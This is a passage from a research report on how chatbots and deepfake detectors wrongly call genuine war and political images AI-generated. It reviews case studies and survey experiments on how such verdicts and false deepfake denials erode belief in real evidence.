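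The photographs of the graves followed within days. Grok placed the graves in Jakarta, Indonesia, but ASL19 also found Grok answers that gave different explanations of the same images. Gemini reportedly placed the graves in Turkey. At the same time, Iranian opposition accounts abroad were calling the foreign minister's photograph AI-generated.

The two false claims contradict each other, since a photograph of graves in Jakarta can't also be an AI invention. Alimardani and Rigot mention no detector or chatbot that prompted the opposition accounts' accusation, which they report was immediate. ASL19 says people often took Grok's wrong answers about the war as confirmation and passed them on, but it gives no example of someone using the Jakarta answer against the grave photographs. The documented doubt about this picture therefore came from people, though the chatbots' answers gave anyone who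 asked a second reason to dismiss it.

People had some reason to be suspicious. The Iranian state has a long record of lying about its own violence, and an AI-made picture of a burial at Minab was circulating. Full Fact reported that the British politician Zarah Sultana had shared the picture and that the forensic expert Siwei Lyu judged it to be AI-generated. The picture did not match the images of graves that Iranian state media had released. Someone who heard that "the Minab burial photo" was fake could easily have thought this meant the genuine one.

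Later verification confirmed that the foreign minister's photograph was genuine, but Alimardani and Rigot do not say when. ASL19 published its corrections of Grok on 27 March, four weeks after the strike.

### A red circle on a Georgian video

The case from Georgia is the least documented. The only account is in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, by Wojciak and anlen (2025) of WITNESS. A video had been presented as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters. When experts working with WITNESS analysed it, a detection tool flagged it as AI. Parts of the picture were blurred, and a red circle marked a detail that mattered to the case. The experts recognised the blurring and the circle as ordinary editing meant to direct attention, and overruled the tool.

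Wojciak and anlen do not report anyone using the verdict in court or in public, so experts caught the error before it did any known harm. They also don't say who requested the analysis or why, so it is unclear whether anyone had already doubted the video. Because the video was evidence against protesters, a false finding that it was made with AI could have helped the defendants, whereas in war cases such findings mostly harm victims.

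Overruling the flag did not settle whether the video was fair evidence. In August 2025, Civil.ge's *Liveblog* (2025) reported on another Georgian trial, in which a forensic bureau found that video evidence against two activists had been spliced together from different footage. Nothing identifies it as the video that WITNESS handled. But the case shows why a court needs to know more than whether AI was involved, since people can edit footage misleadingly without AI.

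### What it takes to prove that something is real

Alimardani and Rigot's essay, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2026, gives the fullest account of what false accusations do to witnesses. In Minab, the families of the dead had to prove that their losses were real. Saeed Ismail, who was displaced from northern Gaza at 22, went online to raise money for food. Users of the social network Bluesky noticed garbled English embroidered on his blanket, a common flaw in cheap textiles, and decided that he was an AI creation. He spent hours arguing that he existed.

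The essay also describes a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. In April 2024, somebody used AI to give him a third leg, and the doctored version circulated as supposed proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the doctored version kept circulating.

In all of these examples, and in that of the aid-site video from Rafah, the accusers were people. The essay mentions no detector or chatbot that called the evidence fake. The essay is good evidence of how a false accusation harms the accused, but it can't show how much machine verdicts add to that harm. They could plausibly make it worse, because a bare score of 97% gives the accused nothing specific to rebut, whereas Ismail could answer a claim about his blanket by explaining the blanket.

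Grok's answers led directly to accusations against people who published the work of Omar al-Qattaa, an AFP photographer in Gaza. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), an AFP report, describes his picture of Mariam Dawwas, a severely underfed nine-year-old, in her mother's arms on 2 August 2025. Her mother told AFP that Mariam's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine. Grok said that the picture showed a different girl, in Yemen in 2018. People shared that answer widely and accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photo, of spreading disinformation. Grok had earlier said that another of al-Qattaa's pictures was taken in Yemen in 2016, and internet users then accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for publishing it.

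In both cases the reported accusations were against the publishers, but they also cast doubt on al-Qattaa's honesty as a photographer. The report does not describe any lasting damage to his career. Grok eventually retracted its answer about Mariam, but the next day its answers to other users placed the photo in Yemen. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation doesn't normally change the model, so the photographer or publisher may have to rebut the same claim again. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed the photo in Yemen, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP articles.

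Fact-checkers and forensic experts do most of the checking. Wojciak and anlen say that proving a recording authentic is much harder than showing that it is fake. One impossible detail can expose a fake, but to authenticate a recording, experts have to rule out many kinds of manipulation, and they often need local knowledge. For example, a native Spanish speaker trained in linguistics had to study speech rhythms and grammar to help confirm a recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales.

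WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* gives some figures from the first two years of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which fact-checkers and rights groups can send suspicious media to experts. Detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of the cases. In 33%, the experts turned to other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing the accounts involved. One case was a photo of a Ukrainian soldier who was allegedly giving a Nazi salute. The tools disagreed, and the experts had to work out by hand what the picture showed. (He was balancing on his prosthetic limbs.)

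The 36% can't be read as a false accusation rate, because it includes inconclusive results and missed fakes, and because people send the force material they couldn't resolve themselves. Nearly two thirds of the cases were audio recordings and only 5% were images, so the figure is also weak evidence about photographs. It does show that even specialists with advanced tools often need to do more than run a detector.

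Sam Gregory, the head of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups are now having conflict footage checked before anyone challenges it, because they expect opponents to call any damning evidence AI-generated. This takes expert time away from footage that may be fake, but it could shorten the delay if an accusation comes.

It is unclear how much that delay matters. Alimardani and Rigot argue that verification tends to arrive after people have formed their view of an event, and that a false claim succeeds if it creates "an interval of doubt". The Los Angeles case partly fits this argument, with hundreds of thousands of views within two days even though a correction was available after one. But view counts don't show how many people believed the claim, and the user who started the Afghanistan claim changed her mind when she saw the evidence. None of the case reports measured what the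 audience believed before and after a correction.

### Which cases become known

A false accusation is recorded as false only if someone manages to authenticate the evidence. The café video was filmed in a public place with a known interior, and the business could post its own pictures. The Guard photographs showed signs and pillars, and the military had the opportunity to deny that the soldiers were there.

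Witnesses in more danger may have to leave such details out. During the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, contacts inside the country sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz. Alimardani and Rigot explain that each frame showed only the ground because anyone who raised the phone higher risked being seen. If a detector wrongly called one of these pictures fake, investigators would have almost nothing to match against other images, and the error might never be discovered. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent the evidence that is easiest to discredit.

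Case reports also leave out most correct answers. A chatbot that identifies a war photograph correctly rarely makes the news, whereas an error about a prime minister does. Hive's 96.9% for the café video became a news story in itself, but its 0.1% for the Guard photographs was a supporting detail in a fact-check. Wojciak and anlen write that the mislabelling of authentic content is growing even faster than AI manipulation, but they give no counts for either.

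Researchers could estimate a false accusation rate by starting from users' questions instead of from known errors. According to Michigan Public, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab collected more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran during its first three days. To estimate the rate for the material people ask about, researchers could draw a random sample of such posts, establish which of the pictures and videos were genuine, and count how often Grok called those fake.

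## Experiments on how people respond when genuine content is flagged

Experiments can show how much a wrong verdict changes what people believe, which case reports can't. Researchers choose at random who sees a genuine item with a verdict and who sees it without one. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in belief must come from the verdict. Few such experiments have used genuine material.

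### ChatGPT as a fact-checker

The best-known experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now long out of date. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political news stories, each with a headline and a picture. Half of the headlines were true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the stories, some also saw fact checks by humans, some saw ChatGPT's verdict under each story, and some could click a button to see that verdict.

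ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false was 12.75 percentage points lower (95% interval about 7 to 19) among people who saw its verdicts than among people who saw only the stories. Averaged over all 20 true headlines, the loss is only about 2.6 points, so it is easy to miss in an overall score. The verdicts had no significant effect on discernment, the gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed.

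ChatGPT's uncertain answers also did some harm, raising belief in the two false headlines that received them by 9 points. The human fact checks improved discernment by 18 points, mainly because they raised belief in true headlines by almost 16 points. ChatGPT could hardly have matched this because it confirmed so few true headlines.

Among people who could choose whether to see the verdicts, those who looked were 17 points less likely to believe the four wrongly rejected headlines, but 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The verdicts are unlikely to have caused the second difference, so the people who looked probably already differed from the others. The 12.75-point estimate from the randomly assigned groups is therefore better.

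ChatGPT 3.5's error rates can't be used to estimate those of current chatbots. The drop in belief may still be relevant, because it depends on how people react to a wrong verdict. Newer chatbots write more convincingly and can cite search results, which might make their mistakes more persuasive, but people have also had more time to learn that chatbots make mistakes. There seems to be no direct replication with a newer model to show which effect is larger.

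### When a wrong verdict contradicts a right answer

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a more general estimate. It reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering deepfake videos and news headlines as well as medical images, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. People kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI system was wrong, but switched only 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

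People therefore defer to AI advice less than the word "overreliance" suggests, but wrong advice still overturned one correct judgement in five. The published figures imply that, compared with no advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points and correct advice raised it by about as much. Because these effects are similar in size, whether an AI adviser helps overall depends mostly on how often it is right, which was 77% of the time in these datasets. For someone who mostly checks genuine pictures, how often it is right depends mainly on how often it calls genuine pictures fake.

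Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately, with a second person breaking any tie. In their simulations, this was more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice. But it did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person sided with the AI's wrong answer in 53% of ties. A newsroom using this method might make fewer mistakes in total but call more genuine pictures fake.

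The way a tool presents its answer can also affect how much people rely on it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a document: the full document, relevant passages found by a search tool, and a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages let people work faster with about the same accuracy. The explanations also saved time, but people trusted them too much and made more mistakes. The task used text, so the result may not apply to pictures. If it does, showing people a matching photo with a date would be safer than giving them a written explanation of why the shadows look wrong.

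### Wrong labels on camera photos

Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on pictures in April 2025. Their 1,354 participants, about half from the United States and half from the European Union, each judged 24 social media posts. Each post paired a camera photo or an AI image with a true or false claim, with six posts for each of the four combinations. Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

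The control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image and nothing else. For a third group, Höltervennhoff and colleagues mislabelled two of the six posts in each category, so that four camera photos wrongly carried the label and four AI images lacked it.

Accuracy alone can't show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones or just make them believe less. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore also used two measures from signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology:

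Sensitivity = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Response bias = −½ × [z(share of true claims believed) + z(share of false claims believed)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means a person believes true and false claims equally often. A positive response bias means a person leans towards disbelief.

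Sensitivity averaged 0.47 in the control group, and response bias averaged 0.47 across all groups. Someone with those values would believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones. Participants were very sceptical even without labels, perhaps partly because the instructions asked them to identify posts containing false claims. Labels did not significantly change response bias, but sensitivity was slightly lower, at 0.41, in the two groups that saw them.

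People seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true. The table shows the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points. The figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published statistical model's rounded coefficients.

| Type of post | Both label groups compared with no labels | Mislabelled group compared with correctly labelled group |
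|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | +3 | −4 |
| AI image, true claim | −5 | +5 |
| Camera photo, false claim | −3 | +2 (not significant) |
| Camera photo, true claim | +1 (not significant) | −2 (not significant) |

The bottom right cell concerns false accusations. People believed true posts with camera photos slightly less often when some of those photos carried a wrong label, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

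This is weak evidence that wrong labels do no harm. The comparison covers all six true posts with camera photos, but only two had a wrong label. If those two account for the whole difference, belief in them fell by about 5 or 6 points. The 95% interval for that figure runs from a small rise to a fall of about 14 points, so the result is compatible with no effect and with one as large as DeVerna and colleagues found.

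Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the effect may have missed significance because there were so few trials. That can't be the whole explanation, since they also removed labels from only two of the six AI images in each category and found clear effects. A wrong label on a camera photo may really matter less than a missing label on an AI image, perhaps because people partly trust their own impression that the photo is real.

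The participants were poor at noticing wrong labels. In the mislabelled group, 52.8% thought some human-made images were wrongly labelled, but so did 48.9% of the correctly labelled group, who had seen no such errors. When asked which mistake was worse, 47.5% said both were equally bad, 33.6% chose leaving an AI image unlabelled and 17.4% chose wrongly labelling a photo.

The experiment measured whether people believed the claim, not whether they thought the photo was real. Someone could accept a wrong label and still believe the claim because it sounded plausible. When the photo is itself the evidence, such as a picture of graves, someone who accepted the label would have much less reason to believe the claim, so the label's effect could be larger.

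### A real speech called a deepfake

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested a false accusation against a genuine video of a political speech about the European Union's Green Deal. Participants in the Netherlands saw the speech, and some also saw an invented fact check saying either that the speech contained inaccurate information or that the video was a deepfake. The fact check appeared either right after the video or three days later. The second round had 788 participants.

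The false fact checks made the video seem less credible. The effect lasted at least three days and also appeared when people saw the accusation only after the delay. Support for the policies in the speech did not change. People can evidently doubt a recording without changing their minds about its subject, especially when they have other reasons for their opinion. Doubt may matter more when the recording is the main evidence that something happened.

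Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder charge of inaccuracy. Hameleers and Marquart had expected this, partly because deepfakes were still rare and hard to make. Deepfakes are now common and cheap to make, so people might believe the same accusation more readily today. The accusation also came from a supposed fact-checker, and a detector's score could have a stronger or weaker effect.

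### Doubt without a flag

People often mistake genuine photos for AI-generated ones even when no tool has flagged them. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues had 2,870 British adults read the same article from *The Conversation* about the use of the National Guard against protesters in Los Angeles. Some saw the original news agency photo, with or without its credit, and others saw a closely matched AI image, with or without a label. Participants could then request the outlet's weekly newsletter. Afterwards, they said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

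| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Requested the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photo, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The question allowed only "yes" or "no", so readers who had no idea had to guess, and the 47.2% can't be taken as the share who firmly believed the photo was fake. Almost as many said "yes" about the unlabelled AI image, which suggests that most people couldn't tell the two pictures apart.

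The type of picture had no significant effect on newsletter requests. People's beliefs about the picture were a better predictor. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to request the newsletter, and they rated the outlet lower on accuracy, trustworthiness and quality. This was true even of people who had seen the real photo.

Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief causes the behaviour. But they randomly assigned the pictures, not the beliefs, so the link could have other explanations. Someone who already distrusts the press may be more likely to call a news photo fake and to turn down a newsletter. Participants also answered the question about AI after deciding on the newsletter, so some may have chosen an answer that fitted their decision.

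To address this, Adena and colleagues used a method called instrumental variables. Labelling the AI image raised the share of people who called it AI. Since chance determined who saw the label, any resulting change in opinion of the outlet can't come from people's earlier attitudes. With this method, believing the image was AI still lowered the outlet's quality ratings. The estimated effect on newsletter requests was also negative, but too imprecise to be conclusive.

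The method depends on the label affecting opinions of the outlet only through beliefs about the picture. But one participant wrote that the label suggested the whole article was AI-generated, so the label can affect opinions in other ways. The label also appeared only on the AI image, so the result applies more to people who correctly learn that a picture is AI-generated than to people who wrongly reject a real one.

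Adding the photographer's name and agency reduced mistaken AI verdicts by only about 4 points, so a credit line offers news outlets little protection.

### Warnings that make people doubt everything

General warnings about fakes can also reduce trust in genuine material. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different hearing abilities detect deepfakes, cites earlier evidence that warnings may lead people to call authentic clips fake more often without helping them spot deepfakes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two earlier video studies with the same result.

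Such a warning makes viewers more suspicious but no better at telling fake videos from genuine ones. In signal detection theory, this is a change in response bias but not in sensitivity. Suppose a viewer calls 60% of fake videos and 40% of genuine ones fake, and the warning raises those shares to 69% and 50%, as it might. If 50 of 1,000 videos were fake, the viewer would catch about five more fakes and wrongly reject about 95 more genuine videos.

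Hameleers and Marquart cite research in which readers found news articles less credible after a specific misinformation warning, whether or not the warning was correct. False warnings also made people worse at remembering accurate information.

Labels on individual pictures don't necessarily have this effect. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six authentic news photos, and asked whether the event in each had really happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images. The labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. After people had seen a label, their belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or by 0.024 for authentic photos alone.

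Labels made people slightly more trusting of genuine photos that had none, probably because people expect a platform to label whatever is AI. That expectation could make things worse for a genuine photo with a wrong label, which would lose the added trust and also attract suspicion. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test that case. They found almost the same effect for the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading", which suggests that people treat even a neutral description of how a picture was made as a warning about its content.

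### Crediting AI edits in detail

A more detailed label might help people distinguish a retouched photo from an invented scene. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a prototype social media feed in which creators state which AI technique they used and why, attach the original image and mark the altered areas. A detector checks each post for undisclosed AI use. Fifteen creators uploaded posts about the US-Iran conflict, and 15 other people viewed nine such posts.

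Viewers often approved of a disclosure without trusting the picture. A photo of graves that a creator had openly enhanced with AI averaged 3.47 out of 5 for authenticity, compared with 1.73 for an AI-generated picture of a world leader. A plain AI label would not distinguish between an enhanced photo and a generated picture. But one viewer trusted the graves post less because the edit seemed unnecessary, so even honest disclosure of a light edit can reduce trust in a genuine photo.

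Creators also made mistakes that could discredit real pictures. When describing how the graves photo had been enhanced, one of the 15 chose "scene simulation", a term that suggests the scene was invented. Four marked nearly the whole image as altered. A reader who relied on those records might reject a genuine photo even though no detector had made an error.

LeeYouk used only AI images that the detector had correctly identified, so the experiment provides no evidence about false flags. One viewer did ask, "What if AI is wrong?" Because there were 15 viewers and each category contained different pictures, the ratings are better used to develop ideas for a larger test than to estimate an effect.

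### Whether the effects are too small and brief to matter

Most of these effects are modest. People usually keep their own correct answer, wrong labels on camera photos had no statistically clear effect, and doubts about a speech didn't change policy opinions. Surveys may also exaggerate the effects because they show people a verdict directly and ask them to judge whether something is true, while someone scrolling through a feed may not notice a label.

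But a modest average effect can still change many people's beliefs. If a wrong verdict reaches 100,000 people and lowers belief by 12.75 percentage points, 12,750 fewer of them believe a true report. Surveys could also understate the effect in disputes like the one over the Netanyahu video, where people saw several accusations over several days, often from accounts they trusted. Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided posts that clearly leaned left or right, so their results may not apply to people who want a picture to be fake. DeVerna and colleagues used partisan headlines and found little sign that the effect of ChatGPT's verdicts depended on a participant's party, but they could test this on only four wrongly rejected headlines.

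There is little evidence on how long the doubt lasts. The longest delay in any of these experiments was three days, and it was tested with only one video. Three days is long enough to matter for a breaking story, but the result doesn't show whether the doubt would last for months, until a trial or an official inquiry.

Even less is known about correcting a wrong flag, because none of these experiments measured whether people's belief in a genuine item recovered after they were told the flag was wrong. The nearest evidence comes from *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), in which 110 people judged videos from two deepfake collections and then judged the same videos again in a procedure that included corrective feedback. On one collection, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, and people changed their verdict in 27.55% of cases. Those figures imply that about 16% of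 all judgements went from wrong to right and about 11% from right to wrong. Feedback therefore doesn't reliably restore a correct judgement, but the study tested correction of people's own mistakes, not of a machine's verdict.

A better experiment would show people a genuine news photo with no verdict, a correct verdict or a wrong one. Each verdict would be a real detector score or chatbot answer. Some of those who saw the wrong verdict would get a correction an hour later and others a day later. The researchers would then ask participants whether the photo was real and, separately, whether the event had happened.

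Field experiments are harder, because it would be unethical to plant false accusations against real victims in a live feed. Researchers could instead study errors that chatbots already make. Grok and other chatbots sometimes give different users different answers about the same photo. If users get the wrong answer by chance, researchers could compare their later posts and beliefs with those of users who got the right one. They would have to compare users who asked in similar words, because people who already suspect a fake may phrase the question differently and so get a different answer.

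## Whether wrong verdicts make real evidence easier to deny

People can deny genuine evidence without a detector's support, as when a politician caught on tape says the tape is fake. A wrong verdict adds to the liar's dividend only if it makes such a denial more effective.

### Why warnings about fakes can help liars

The idea comes from two legal scholars, Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*. They describe two ways in which the technology can help someone escape a true accusation. The person can forge a recording that contradicts it, which is risky because somebody may expose the forgery. Or the person can call the genuine evidence a forgery, which requires no technology, only an audience that finds the claim plausible. The argument for the second route has four steps:

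1. Convincing fakes exist, and people hear more and more about them.
2. People therefore become less willing to trust a recording just because it looks and sounds real.
3. This doubt extends to genuine recordings as easily as to fake ones.
4. Someone caught on a genuine recording can appeal to the doubt, and some people will give them the benefit of it.

The liar's dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. Chesney and Citron also expected it to grow because people already distrust the news media and tend to accept whatever suits them. They feared that if people stopped trusting what they saw and heard, power would pass to those with the loudest opinions, which would help authoritarian leaders.

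They did not expect detection software to solve the problem soon. They worried that it would fall behind the forgers, or that people would go on believing a fake after software had exposed it. Software that calls genuine recordings fake creates a different problem. The doubt in the third step is general, since any recording might be fake, but a wrong verdict gives people a reason to doubt a particular recording.

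### Four scandals and two kinds of denial

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript. The researchers then showed some participants a denial they had written for the politician, and showed the others no response.

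The denials came in two versions, each based on a way the dividend might arise. The first, informational uncertainty, stresses how hard it is to know what is true. One model for it was Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's reply to an Amnesty International report: "You can forge anything these days." Schiff and colleagues expected this version to lower belief in the scandal, mainly among independents. The second, oppositional rallying, blames the politician's enemies for the story and gives supporters a reason to rally behind the politician.

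Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each denial raised an index of those answers compared with no response. It covers the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
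| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 groups that read a written report, about 44% of people said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician denied the story. Across all the experiments, denying a written report raised support in seven of eight comparisons, while denying a video did so in only one of four.

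Schiff and colleagues think that people find video harder to disbelieve. The wording of the denials may also have played a part. After a written report, the politician only had to say that the story was false, but after a video, the politician had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe.

The only experiment in which false claims worked against video took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%, though this experiment also recruited people from a different survey company. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false claims may become more effective as awareness grows. Chesney and Citron's argument predicts this, but one result out of four is weak support for it. All the experiments also predate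 today's video generators.

It is less clear that the denials worked by making people think the scandal was untrue. In three experiments, belief did not change significantly. In a fourth, participants were asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some people may reward a politician for fighting back even if they believe the story. A detector's verdict could do little to change their minds, because it bears only on whether the evidence is real.

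Neither denial changed people's trust in the media compared with silence, so the wider loss of trust that Chesney and Citron feared did not appear. However, each participant saw only one or two scandals, and few trusted the media to begin with.

### A later test with video

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a stronger result for video. In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words in a speech. The clip came with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

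On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians who claimed the video was a deepfake scored 4.4 and 4.1, while those who apologised scored 3.0. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but in the statistical analysis this belief accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point total difference in leadership ratings.

The comparison with an apology makes the dividend look large. An apology confirms the misconduct, so the gap combines whatever the politician gained by lying with whatever the politician lost by confessing. Separating the two would require a group that saw no response. The participants also had no stake in either politician and were unlikely to have seen the clips before, which may have made them easier to sway than voters at home.

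People who read the politician's apology still gave one of the videos an average rating of 4.1, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". They had little confidence that the recording was genuine, although the politician had admitted to it.

### What a screenshot adds to a denial

A politician's bare denial should carry little weight, because a politician would probably deny a damaging video whether it was real or fake. A detector's verdict seems more informative because the detector has no stake in the scandal. If a tool flags 90% of fake videos and 10% of genuine ones, a "fake" verdict is nine times as likely for a fake video as for a genuine one, and someone who knows nothing else about the video would be right to take the verdict seriously. A wrong verdict could therefore be more persuasive than a politician's denial.

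The verdict usually comes with a number as well. A score like the 96.9% that Hive gave Netanyahu's café video looks like a measurement, even if the tool is poorly calibrated.

A screenshot of a detection tool's verdict is easy to post, and people can understand it without reading an article. It usually leaves out what they would need to judge the verdict, such as which copy of the video was uploaded, how often the tool is wrong and what other tools found. A real wrong verdict can be more convincing than a forged screenshot because other people can upload the same file, get the same answer and take it as confirmation, even though they have only repeated the tool's mistake.

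A wrong machine verdict may help a politician most against video, which participants in Schiff and colleagues' study were reluctant to disbelieve on a politician's word. The verdict could give them a reason to doubt what they saw. But if politicians benefit from false denials mainly because people are loyal to them or admire them for fighting back, a screenshot of the verdict would add little.

### Trying tools until one says "fake"

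Someone who wants a "fake" verdict can keep trying tools until one provides it. In NewsGuard's audit, the five tools wrongly flagged 40%, 20%, 6.7%, 0% and 0% of the genuine war photographs. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one tool would flag a given genuine photo would be:

1 − (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.933 × 1 × 1) = 55%

Most of this comes from the worst two tools, which together give a 52% chance. The two tools with no errors add nothing, but if each really flagged 5% of genuine photographs, the total would be 60%.

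Searching in this way makes the resulting screenshot much weaker evidence than it looks. AI or Not flagged all 15 heavily edited pictures and one of the 15 genuine ones, so its "fake" verdict alone was 15 times as likely for a heavy edit as for a genuine photo. Someone who began with a 5% suspicion that a photo was fake could reasonably raise it to 44%. But if the person posting the screenshot had tried all five tools and would have posted any "fake" verdict, the screenshot shows only that at least one tool flagged the photo. That happened with every heavy edit and would happen with 55% of genuine photos. It is therefore 1.8 times as likely for a heavy edit, which raises the suspicion from 5% to about 9%.

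In practice, errors are not independent, because tools trained on similar pictures tend to make the same mistakes, and a blurred or heavily compressed photo can fool several at once. When errors overlap, fewer photos get any wrong verdict. The 55% is near the middle of the 40% to 67% range that the audit's counts allow.

Photographs also vary around the average. A sharp press photo might pass every tool, while a grainy phone picture might fail several. A person denying evidence can choose which copy to upload. Recompression alone can push a genuine photo over a detector's threshold, so trying a few screenshots or crops gives them extra chances to get a "fake" verdict. Asking a chatbot repeatedly gives them more, since some chatbots change their answer when asked again.

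This can happen even if no one searches dishonestly. If many people check a disputed photo with different tools and post only the surprising answers, the public sees only the "fake" verdicts.

### A leaked recording and a rumoured death in Sudan

In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied how people in Sudan's civil war reacted to two false claims that recordings were deepfakes. In 2023 somebody leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two other men about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol said on X that opponents had made it with AI, and pointed out that samples of the men's voices were publicly available. Investigations found the recording genuine.

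Among 105 of the most-liked replies, 91.4% rejected his denial and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters said that AI could not yet have produced the inside jokes, local expressions or overlapping voices. Others cited his reputation, and one told him that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. Some had used AI tools themselves to see what they could generate.

The most-liked replies to an unpopular politician are a poor sample of public opinion, and people who believed him may have said nothing. Voice generators have also improved since 2023, so overlapping voices would give the same commenters less reason to rule out AI now.

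The other false claim was much more successful. Early in the war, supporters of the army said that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, had died and that every later video of him was AI-generated. Mohamed reports that deepfake detection contradicted the claim. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour, and 47.4% distrusted the video or were unsure about it.

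Mohamed calls this a "perceived deepfake" because much of the pressure to reject the videos came from the audience. Ardol was defending himself, whereas many Sudanese wanted Hemedti to be dead, as a punishment or because his death might end the war. The survey doesn't show how many doubters had heard of the detection result, so it is unclear whether they were unpersuaded by it or hadn't heard of it.

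People also judged a deepfake largely on political grounds. Mohamed examined 106 comments on a fabricated recording of the army's leader, and 82.1% rejected the post containing it. But only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. More than a third attacked the source, and some commenters accepted the recording as genuine and defended what the general seemed to say in it. Those who rejected the post were right to do so, but their reasons would have applied equally well to a genuine recording.

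### Officials who don't say which images are fake

Ardol denied one recording, which investigators could then examine, but a vaguer denial is harder to disprove. Asked about police violence in Catalonia in 2017, the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis said he had "seen fake photos that date back to 2012". Some of the pictures may well have been old, but his remark cast doubt on all of them.

In October 2026, days after riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest for their own election campaigns (AFP, *マクロン氏、仏暴動を自らの選挙運動に利用する外国首脳を非難*, 2026, in Japanese). He also criticised AI-generated images of scenes that, in his words, never happened (Boero, *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*, 2026). The newsletter Popular AI points out that he did not identify the images (*Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, 2026).

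Macron had grounds for the complaint. In *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Lee and Summers found both AI-generated videos and old footage presented as showing the riots. One widely shared picture seemed to show an older couple whom rioters had robbed and stripped to their underwear. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers found a SynthID watermark in it.

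There is no evidence that Macron was trying to discredit a genuine recording. But a statement like his, which is true of some images, doesn't name a file, so no detector can test it and anyone can apply it to other images. If a detector later wrongly flags genuine riot footage, anyone can present the result as an example of what the president meant.

### The case that machine verdicts hardly matter

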